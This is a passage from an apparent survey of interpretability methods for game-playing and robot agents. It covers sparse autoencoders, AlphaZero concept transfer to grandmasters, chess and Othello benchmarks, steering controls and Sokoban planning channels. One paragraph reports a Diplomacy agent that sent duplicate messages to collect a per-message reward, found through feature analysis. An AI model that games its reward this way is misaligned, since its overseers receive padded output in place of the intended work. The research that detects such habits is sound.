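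A single frame also can't show how fast a ball is moving. If the agent has a memory, a feature may depend on something that happened several moves earlier, which the frame can't show either. Clips show movement, but they also contain more events that a person could mistake for the cause of the feature's activation. Zhang and colleagues used both clips and an average image of each cluster. An average image brings out things that stay in one place, such as walls and ledges, and blurs things that move.

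It's also harder to check a description automatically. A language model can usually detect a mention of an empire in a paragraph, but when it has to detect a pinned bishop in a picture, its errors will make a good description look bad. In games, unlike text, a simulator can provide the exact answer, as long as someone can turn the description into a rule.

In robots that follow instructions, researchers can link some of the backbone's features to words, but usually not the features that control movement.

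### Teaching a concept without naming it

Some features may have no suitable name. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent ideas that people don't have. They may also have discarded information the network no longer needs for choosing a move, or stored it in a form the test couldn't detect.

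In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their method uses convex optimisation (finding the smallest solution that satisfies a set of constraints) instead of an SAE. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes the method in detail.

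The method starts from AlphaZero's search. In a given position, the search prefers one line of play to others that it also considered. At each step t of these lines, the network has an activation z⁺ on the preferred line and z⁻ on a worse one. The researchers look for a vector v that solves

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₙ|

such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t.

The constraint requires the concept to be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the worse one. A vector of zeros would satisfy this, so in practice the two sides have to differ by some margin. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also use worse lines that branch off later, which add constraints and make it harder for an unrelated vector to fit. Poupart later built the same kind of comparison into a dictionary.

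"Sparse" here means that the vector v has few non-zero entries, whereas in an SAE it means that each activation is described with few features. The method also finds one vector at a time and doesn't try to reconstruct the activation, so it doesn't produce a full list of the layer's features.

The positions are unlabelled, but the researchers chose ones from AlphaZero's games on which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This choice favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late in training.

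Many of the resulting vectors are useless or apply to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected other positions in which the preferred line satisfied the same constraints. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. If the concept is useful, training on these positions should help the earlier version more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.

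The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, first on its own games and then on grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the better fit however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty test can show that a pattern is better represented in AlphaZero's games than in a sample of human ones, but a grandmaster might know an idea and rarely get the chance to play it.

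Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a teaching experiment. Each solved four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what a concept was called or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

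| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 puzzles correct to 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because a net gain of 11 puzzles from eight gains, three ties and two losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32 across concepts. The average gain would still be more than twice a standard error of 0.32.

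It's harder to tell what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The study compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Giving some grandmasters solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the particular concepts. With four grandmasters and four puzzles per concept at each stage, the puzzles in the last stage may also have happened to be easier for some concepts. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

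One concept shows why naming is difficult. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves its bishop to g5, where Black's pawn attacks it from h6, and then retreats it to e3, although the grandmaster had suggested going to e3 directly. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king.

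Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as using tactics against weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals. That would fit a great deal of good chess, so a reader couldn't use the description to sort new positions. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two examples have in common. They also linked the vector to labelled concepts and found connections with space and recapturing, but these don't define the concept either. Still, the grandmaster who studied the examples went from none of four puzzles correct to two of four.

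### What a search without labels gains

With every approach in this section except the puzzles, researchers end up describing a feature in human terms. If they have to use concepts they already know, searching without labels may seem pointless.

Peng and colleagues reply that a familiar concept can still count as "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question. Everyone knows what surprise is, for example, but a researcher might not have thought of it as a reason people click on a headline. The search can still find it because it doesn't require a list of concepts in advance.

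The Diplomacy agent earned a small reward for each message it sent while players were planning their moves, and one feature tracked its sending of duplicates. Looking into this, the researchers noticed that the agent also wrote duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both habits. Another feature tracked whether the agent used the right command to end a phase of the game. This feature began to separate a successful run from a failed one in round 6 of training, three rounds before their rewards diverged. Both behaviours are easy to describe, and a probe could have detected them, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

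This advantage is easy to lose when researchers choose the names. *Discover-then-Name* can only use words from its vocabulary. Ahmed and colleagues' list for robots had no name for a feature that responded to one particular kitchen, and Yan and colleagues dropped features that a language model rated uninteresting. An unexpected concept can therefore get the closest available name, even if it is wrong, or disappear from the results. Studies that filter features this way should at least report how many they left unnamed.

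*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for machine concepts. For example, researchers called one neuron in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Calling its concept "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would remind people that it probably differs from the human concept. People easily forget this when the name is familiar, because they tend to look for human-like ideas in networks.

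Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be able to describe anything if one uses enough of them, but they argue that long descriptions are too clumsy to use and combine, just as it would be tiresome to talk about houses without the word "house". This is a good argument for coining words for a few important concepts that come up often. It's less convincing for a dictionary with thousands of entries, since nobody could learn that many new words, and each feature already has a number that doesn't suggest a misleading meaning.

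A feature's number can be enough of a name if it comes with a record of when the feature is active and what it does. For feature 212, the record might read: "Active beside openings on the left, mostly late in the level; about four times as strong when a key is close; makes a left turn more likely." This still uses human words, but they describe frames and actions that anyone can check, and nobody has to decide yet whether the feature represents keys. A researcher can use the record to predict when the feature will be active in a new level, and correct the record if the prediction is wrong.

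The drawback is the amount of work. BT4's dictionaries alone have 491,520 features, and nobody will read that many records. Researchers will still need short names, even rough ones, to search them.

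## How can a feature's name be tested?

A researcher can use a record like the one for feature 212 to predict when the feature will be active in a new level and how the agent will behave if someone changes the feature. Recordings are enough to check the first prediction, but checking the second requires editing the network while it runs.

### Precision, recall and base rates

To check when a feature is active, a researcher needs a rule that a program can apply to every input and a threshold above which the feature counts as active. Precision is how often the rule holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the rule holds.

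Suppose the rule is "a bishop can reach this square". In some set of chess positions it holds on 1,000 squares, and the feature is active on 100 squares, 90 of them correctly. Precision is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Recall is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is only 0.16, because a low value of either one pulls it down.

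How much the 90% means depends on the base rate, the share of all squares on which the rule holds. The table keeps the feature and the 1,000 squares the same but changes the size of the whole set.

| Squares in the set | Base rate | Correct activations expected by chance | Correct activations observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 50 | 90 |
| 1,176 | 85% | 85 | 90 |

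In the last row, a feature that picked 100 squares at random would get at least 90 right about one time in ten, so the precision is hardly evidence for the name. A high base rate also inflates F1. A feature that is always active carries no information, but its recall is 100% and its precision equals the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.92 at a base rate of 85%.

A name's precision and recall also depend on the threshold for counting a feature as active. A key was nearby on 230 of the 1,000 frames where feature 212 was active, so "near a key" has a precision of 23%. If only the 200 strong frames count as active, precision rises to 95%. If a key was nearby on 400 frames in the whole recording, raising the threshold lowers recall only from 58% to 48%, so a poor name can look good. The precision and recall figures for BT4 would also change with a different threshold.

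### Tests with a known board

A more systematic test starts with a list of concepts and counts how many of them a dictionary contains. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to two small language models. Both were trained without reinforcement learning to continue game transcripts, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The transcripts list only moves, so the networks must infer where the pieces are, but a program can replay each game and label every square.

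The researchers fitted more than 500 SAEs for each game to activations of 512 numbers, taken after the sixth of eight layers. They scored the SAEs in two ways. For coverage, they found the feature and threshold with the highest F1 for each concept on the list, then averaged these best scores:

coverage = average over concepts g of [ highest F1 of any feature, at any threshold, for g ]

In the board reconstruction test, each feature was given every label that it predicted with at least 95% precision over 1,000 games. For 1,000 other games, each board was then rebuilt from the labels of the active features and scored against the real board using F1.

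Coverage and reconstruction scores can differ a lot. For example, a feature that is active only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 has perfect precision for both pieces. It misses every board with just one of them, so it adds little to coverage, but it can still help reconstruct the whole position when combined with hundreds of similar features. The table gives the best scores for the positions of the pieces.

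| Method | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The dictionaries contain most of the board, but seldom with one feature for each piece on each square. The probes do better on every score, so the activations hold information that the dictionaries miss. (An appendix to the paper gives lower chess scores for the dictionaries, 0.41 and 0.67.)

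Karvonen and colleagues also tested concepts that matter for strategy. Their results for the untrained network show why base rates matter.

| Concept | Probe, trained network (F1) | SAE coverage, trained network | SAE coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| The player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
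| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The feature for being in check is evidence of something the network learned. The feature for being able to give check scores 0.54, but this isn't evidence of learning, because a dictionary for an untrained network scores almost as well. Even a feature that is always active would score 0.52 if the player could give check in 35% of positions. A feature that tracks the move number can predict whether queens are on the board, because they usually are early in a game.

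The researchers had the same problem with pieces that hadn't moved yet, so they left them out when scoring piece positions. An SAE for the chess model's first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.01 without the unmoved pieces and 0.52 with them. The equivalent for a game agent would be a property such as "the exit is on the right" in levels that always put it there.

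The researchers acknowledge that both scores count only concepts on the list. A feature for an idea that chess players have no word for raises neither score. The scores are therefore useful for choosing between dictionaries, as Jiao and colleagues did for Maia-2, but they can't measure whether a dictionary has found new concepts.

In November 2026, Cao, Hindupur and Ba returned to the Othello test in *From States to Dynamics* and compared eight SAE designs. With each design's usual settings, the average number of active features ranged from about 32 to 1,808, so differences in scores might reflect sparsity. They therefore chose one dictionary of 8,192 entries from each design, with 184 to 260 active features. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, partly because the dictionaries came from two sources that scaled the activations differently. Even so, the range means that one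 SAE's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it, and many studies of agents try only one design.

Cao and colleagues also point out that the Othello coverage score can't reach 1. The scoring program divides by 192 properties but skips the 64 that concern empty squares, so the maximum is 128/192, or 0.667. If the 0.52 in the table above comes from the same calculation, it is 78% of the maximum, and the gap between dictionaries and probes is smaller than it looks.

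They then tested whether the activations show that a move breaks the rules, which isn't a property of the board. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and measured how much the activation changed from each turn to the next. Unusually small changes tended to mark the illegal move. The size of the change detected illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.68 on the original activations and about 0.75 on the strengths of the best dictionary's features, while a probe trained on labelled moves reached 0.94 on other games. The 0.75 is probably a little too high, since it is the best of eight results on the same 500 games. The test also shows only a correlation, because nobody changed the activations to see whether the network would then play an illegal move.

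### Changing a feature while the agent acts

A feature can match its name perfectly and still have no effect on play, like the Ms. Pac-Man feature for losing the last life. Researchers have to change a feature to find out whether the agent uses it.

The simplest way to test a feature's name is to ablate the feature and check whether the agent fails in the way you would expect from the name. In CoinRun, removing the buzzsaw feature caused collisions with buzzsaws and hardly any other failures. That pattern is far more informative than a lower score alone would have been.

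Ablation sets a feature to zero, which is an ordinary value for a feature that is usually inactive. But some features are strong throughout a task, and removing one of these puts the network in a state it may never have been in. This could be part of why removing almost any strong feature from π0.5's action expert stops the robot. Jin and colleagues also tried weaker edits, multiplying a feature's strength by values between 0 and 1. In all four layers they tested, success rose from near zero to normal, mostly within a narrow range of multipliers. For a feature that is always on, a fairer test would replace its strength with its average, or with its value on a similar frame where the rule doesn't hold.

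Steering has the opposite problem. It can produce an effect that the feature doesn't produce by itself in ordinary play, because researchers often set the feature far above its normal strength. Suppose a feature's strength ranges from 0 to 3 in ordinary play. A later neuron makes the agent turn left when its input is above 1, and the feature adds 0.2 to that input for each unit of strength. In ordinary play the feature adds at most 0.6, which isn't enough to cause a turn by itself. If a researcher sets it to 20, it adds 4 and the agent turns left every time. That result doesn't justify naming the feature "turn left", because any other direction that overlaps slightly with what the neuron reads would do the same at that strength. This is the objection to the out-of-range edits in Heist, and it may also apply to the larger multipliers in Maia-2.

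Keeping each feature below its recorded maximum doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. For example, a feature for an attack by the opponent's queen may be set to a normal strength in a position where that queen has already been captured. It is safer to copy the feature's value from a recorded situation similar to the current one, then check that the edited activation vector has a typical length and that activations in later layers stay within their usual range.

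A steering effect also needs a control. Any sufficiently large change will affect an agent, so the control has to change the activation by the same amount on the same frames. A completely random direction is a weak control because it may have little effect on anything that later layers use. In a layer of 512 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.035. Stricter controls use other features that are equally active, or random directions drawn to vary in the same way as the activations.

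Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, used random dictionaries as controls on small agents. The agents had learned a bargaining game and Goofspiel, a bidding card game, against an opponent that moved at random. For each agent, the researchers combined a few directions from a 192-entry dictionary into one steering direction. They did the same with eight random dictionaries of the same size, using the same selection procedure. They also tried pushing the action scores directly. Every condition used the same random numbers for the game, the agent and the opponent, so differences in play came from the edit and not from luck.

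In bargaining, the dictionary's directions worked nearly as well as the direct push, but in Goofspiel they had a smaller effect than the best of eight random dictionaries. Without this control, the Goofspiel result might have been mistaken for evidence that the SAE had found something useful. Beating all eight would still have been modest evidence, because a dictionary no better than the random ones would do so one time in nine. Xiao and Wilson combined several directions, so neither result tests the name of a single feature.

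Finally, researchers have to let the agent keep acting after the edit. In this closed-loop test, a small change in one action changes the next observation, which changes the next action. This can reveal effects that a single step would miss, but it can also hide what the feature does. For example, if an edit makes a robot arm stall, the attempt fails whatever the feature represents. It therefore helps to record the change in the first action as well as the final outcome, and to start the edited and unedited runs from the same saved state.

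Closed-loop tests also need many runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 70% to 60%, a researcher needs about 350 independent episodes per condition. Running that many takes little time or effort in an Atari game but a great deal of both on a physical robot.

### Do trained dictionaries beat random ones?

Researchers usually judge SAEs by a few standard scores. If high scores show that a dictionary has found real features, a partly random dictionary should score much worse. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial data and language models.

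The artificial data used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of about 20 of them. Four SAE designs were then fitted to these activations, each with exactly 3,200 entries and the correct sparsity. When every direction was equally common, top-k recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs, found three of the 3,200.

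In a more realistic version, some directions were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but top-k recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%. The directions they missed were the rare ones. This is worrying for work on agents, because rare situations are often the ones a researcher wants to understand. Many agent studies use top-k, which did best here, but Jin and colleagues used BatchTopK.

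For the language models, Korznikov and colleagues fitted three restricted kinds of SAE. In the first, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the encoder. In the second, they fixed the encoder at random values and trained the directions. In the third, they started the directions at random values and trained them, but kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting point at 0.8 or more. The table compares them with ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2, a small language model from Google. The rows come from different SAE designs and sparsity levels, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

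| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random | Directions fixed | Encoder fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Predicting a label from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The dictionaries with near-random directions match the trained ones on almost every measure, but "near random" understates how much they could learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction learned in training, which is very large in a layer of 2,304 numbers. Dictionaries with truly fixed parts are clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts, though they do surprisingly well at predicting labels. With 73,728 features to choose from,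 some will match almost any label by chance.

The experiment is a strong argument against relying on these scores and a weaker one against SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present it as a criticism of how people evaluate dictionaries.

Nobody seems to have tried the restricted dictionaries on a game-playing agent or a robot, but there is some related evidence. The Goofspiel result is consistent with the criticism. Ahmed and colleagues' naming test for OpenVLA is evidence against it, because some dictionary features passed and no random directions did. That test was harder to pass by luck because the names had to hold on new data.

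In the Othello and chess tests, the dictionaries for untrained networks show how much of a score comes from the inputs alone. A good study of an agent would include this control and also test a random dictionary on the trained network, to measure how much of the score comes from having many directions to choose from.

### Are the benchmarks reliable?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested several measures of overall quality from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs on language models. Chanin ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single results must be before the difference is likely to be real.

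| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting labels from one feature, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Predicting labels from one feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 0.086 |

Targeted probe perturbation removes the features tied to one class, such as a profession, and checks whether this reduces the accuracy of a probe for that class more than that of probes for other classes. In the version with 50 features, the smallest reliable difference between scores is almost as large as the score itself. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier and checks whether removing some features corrects the bias.

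These two tests also failed in other ways. With 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would mean that training makes a dictionary worse. Chanin also fitted 35 SAEs to artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Targeted probe perturbation scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how well an SAE had recovered those features. On spurious correlation removal, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Predicting labels from a few features worked much better, with scores that had correlations of up to 0.87 with recovery, and the version with 113 datasets was the most reliable test overall.

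Even the good tests did not reliably detect small differences. When Chanin compared four similar SAE designs, each trained from three random starts, only seven of 34 scores clearly distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. If a researcher trains each design only once, the best result may be due to the random start rather than the design.

The noise figures also help interpret the random-dictionary study, which used the same layer of the same language model. In its main results, random dictionaries scored 0.69 at predicting labels and trained ones scored 0.72, a gap smaller than the 0.035 needed for a reliable difference. For automatic descriptions, the scores were 0.87 and 0.90. That gap is larger than the 0.016 needed, so the trained dictionaries probably do have a small advantage there.

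These results come from language models and artificial data, and several of the tests need text, so the results are only weak evidence about whether any particular score works on agents. But the OpenVLA reconstructions are one example of a misleading score, because they were accurate and still stopped the robot.

### Retraining and missed inputs

A name is of limited use if the feature disappears when someone fits the dictionary again. To check this, researchers fit a second SAE from a different random start and look for each feature's closest match by cosine similarity. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of features in language models were shared between such runs, which Chanin cites as a reason for doubt.

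Later work makes this instability between runs less worrying. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run. The stable features contributed most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but groups of them covered much the same directions from one run to the next. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also cites evidence that dictionaries cover similar spaces even when their individual features differ.

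For example, suppose an agent represents the bearing of a target as a point on a circle. One dictionary might learn four entries, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and another might learn entries at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If a match requires 0.8, the two dictionaries share no features, although they describe the same circle. "Bearing of the target" may then be a natural unit of the network, but "target at 45 degrees" and "target at 90 degrees" are not.

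Researchers have repeated the seed test on robot policies, with mixed results. Jin and colleagues report that variance explained and task success stayed about the same with new seeds, but at most two of the five top-ranked features had a match. Ahmed and colleagues' two OpenVLA dictionaries agreed much better on their named features. However, the two tests measure different things, and a ranking can change just because two features swap places.

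A feature can also be stable and still miss inputs that fit its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this in a language model without using feature names. They gave another model 15 texts on which a feature was active and asked it to write ten similar ones. Sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate the feature. It resembles recall but doesn't require a written rule, so a low score can't be the result of a bad rule.

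Most of the 1,347 features that were easy to interpret did well, but 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether poor texts had caused the failures, people compared some of these texts with the original examples. They judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real examples. Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, mainly those that were too rare or needed a longer text to become active, and the excluded features may do worse on this test. Sensitivity, the share of new texts on which a feature is active, was also lower on average in larger dictionaries.

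The low recall of some BT4 features suggests a similar problem in chess networks, although in that case the rule itself may be too broad. A generated game would allow a cleaner test, because a program could change the background, the enemies or the distance to the exit in a frame where a feature is active, and record which changes switch the feature off.

### A test for an agent

These results suggest a way to test the name of a feature in an agent. Feature 212, from the game with the corridors and the key, is an example.

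1. Divide the levels into three groups: one to fit the dictionary, one to choose the name and one to test it. Keep whole levels together. The test group should include levels that break the usual coincidences, here with the key on the right near the start and with openings on the left where there is no key.

2. Write down the name, the rule, the threshold and the expected effect on behaviour before looking at the test levels. Comparing 2,000 features with 50 rules gives 100,000 pairs, and a check that lets through 1% of bad matches would approve about 1,000 of them.

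3. Report precision, recall and the base rate, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of levels rather than the number of frames. If a name holds in 95 of 100 levels, the standard error is about two percentage points, even if the levels contain a million frames.

4. Give the same rule to the network's original channels, to a random dictionary and to a dictionary fitted to an untrained copy of the agent. Each should get the same chance to offer its best match. The original numbers can be hard to beat. On three language models, Xiao and Wilson found that single coordinates of the activations identified labels better than single dictionary features in all 18 comparisons.

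5. Fit the dictionary again from several random starts and test the closest match to feature 212 in each one. If there is no close match, check whether a small group of features follows the rule together. In that case the name belongs to the group.

6. Change the feature during play, using strengths recorded in similar situations, and compare the result with equally large changes to other active features. Run enough episodes from the same starting points, and count the behaviour that the name predicts as well as the score.

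Levels with an opening on the left and no key can be used to test two names for feature 212, "near a key" and "opening on the left". If the feature is active in these levels, and reducing it makes the agent less likely to turn left, then "near a key" is the wrong name and the result supports "opening on the left".

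## Do dictionaries reveal more than channels or labelled probes?

The clearest comparison of dictionaries, channels and probes comes from the Sokoban agent, because researchers have studied it in all three ways.

### The Sokoban agent

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* studies an agent that has to push four boxes onto four targets. The hidden state of each of its three recurrent layers has 32 channels. The researchers kept the SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had features they could interpret by eye. They list seven such features from a last-layer SAE with eight features active per square. Three describe the board and four predict the agent's next move.

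The table compares six of the seven with the matching single channels, using F1 scores in per cent.

| Concept | Single channel | SAE feature | Probe on all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target squares | 97.8 | 98.0 | – |
| Unsolved targets and boxes | 92.8 | 90.7 | – |
| Solved targets | 93.0 | 91.6 | – |
| Next move is down | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Next move is left | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Next move is right | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |

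For the board concepts, features and channels differ by about two points at most.

The gap for moves, 5.9 points on average, comes mostly from recall. The feature for "left" has higher precision than the channel (96.1% compared with 85.5%) but lower recall (63.2% compared with 84.6%). Top-k may be partly responsible, since it sets a relevant feature to zero whenever eight others are stronger. The dictionary may also have split "left" among several features, in which case a group of them would score better than the best one alone.

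The probe could combine all the channels, but it scored at most about three points higher than a single channel. If the network had spread these concepts over several channels, the probe should have had a much larger advantage. This comparison covers only concepts the researchers recognised in the dictionary, though, so it provides little evidence about what else the agent represents.

### Reading the channels directly

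In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went back to the same network and inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Where a box will be pushed in one direction | 20 |
| Where the agent will move in one direction | 10 |
| Several of these directions combined | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
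| Locations of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| Nothing the researchers could name | 21 |

They call the first three groups path channels because together these groups hold the agent's plan. For example, strong activity at a square in a "box goes right" channel means the agent plans to push a box right from that square. Some of these channels mainly cover the next ten moves, while others cover moves up to about 50 steps away.

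To test whether path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from the current board. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger effect isn't just due to the number of channels.

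They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. Edits to the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier study's box probe, a difference within the uncertainty. For the agent's own movement, channel edits worked in 53.2% of cases and probe edits in 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave some weight to channels that correlate with the plan but don't control it, which would explain how a probe can predict an action well but be a poor tool for changing it.

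Knowing what the channels represent made it possible to interpret the weights between them. A convolution kernel computes a channel's new value at a square from the values at that square and its neighbours. Some kernels in the Sokoban agent extend a planned path forwards from a box, one square at a time in the direction of the push. Others extend it backwards from a target. The kernels that connect different directions are weaker, so the plan tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

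Walls produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase a route that leads nowhere. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values positive when a planned path was about to fade. This kept the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels and 48.9% for the short-range ones. They suggest that negative values in the short-range channels also have other uses, such as choosing between two routes.

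The analysis also led to a way to improve the agent. On large boards, the activity faded before the two ends of a plan could meet. Multiplying the kernels that update the hidden state by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares. It had previously failed above 15 by 15. Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels and kernels.

An ordinary SAE would make this mechanism harder to see because its feature strengths can't be negative. In the last layer, one channel is positive for unsolved targets and negative for solved ones, and the SAE split it into two features. Erasing a path could likewise look like one feature replacing another. The kernels also connect channels rather than features, so a researcher would first have to translate them through the encoder and decoder.

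Still, about half of the channels either combine several directions or have no name. A dictionary would be most likely to reveal something new in these channels, but the features listed in the 2024 study all match single channels.

### Why a dictionary may add little

One possible reason is that the Sokoban agent has little superposition to undo. If so, dictionaries should help more in networks that have more to store. Evidence from larger networks fits this explanation. Chess players rated dictionary features in Leela's BT4 network far above its neurons, and in OpenVLA some dictionary features passed Ahmed and colleagues' naming test while no single neuron did. But these networks also differ from the Sokoban agent in design and training. A cleaner test would be to train the same agent with 8, 16, 32 and 64 channels and see whether the dictionary's advantage grows as the number of channels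 falls.

The network's design may also lead it to represent concepts in single channels. Many convolutional networks apply ReLU to each channel separately. The Sokoban agent's hidden state uses tanh and sigmoid functions instead, also channel by channel. If a concept is spread over several channels, these functions distort each part separately, so it may be easier for the network to keep the concept in one channel.

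If this explanation is right, channels should be readable after such functions and unreadable in purely linear layers. The Sokoban agent has both kinds, and Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the weights of its linear image encoder only after multiplying them by those of the next layer. The CoinRun agent also fits, because its NMF factors consisted almost entirely of single channels. But a transformer's feed-forward neurons also go through such a function one at a time, and those in BT4 were hard to interpret. Alignment may therefore fail when a layer has too much to store.

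Other explanations concern how a network stores a quantity. In Heist, the targets may share one direction and differ in its strength. Checking only whether a feature is active would miss this difference, but a rule based on ranges of the feature's strength could recover it.

A concept may also lie in how the activations change rather than in any single activation. The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that the F1 score of a probe predicting the boxes' future directions rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during these circles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. The agent seems to walk in circles to give itself time to plan.

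However, a probe for "the agent is walking in a circle" reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes. A dictionary fitted to one moment at a time might never contain a feature for this behaviour, which unfolds over time. Illegal moves in Othello are similar, since the size of the change between turns helped to reveal them.

Finally, a network may represent a quantity as a curve or a plane, which an ordinary dictionary has to divide among several features.

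### Features with several dimensions

A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several directions instead of one. The reconstruction is

x̂ = D₁f₁ + D₂f₂ + … + Dₙfₙ.

With blocks of three, each f is a vector of three numbers and each D contains three directions. The encoder keeps the k blocks whose vectors are longest and sets the others to zero. A vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its three numbers show which version is present. For example, a block for a target's bearing θ could contain (cos θ, sin θ, 0), which has length one at every angle.

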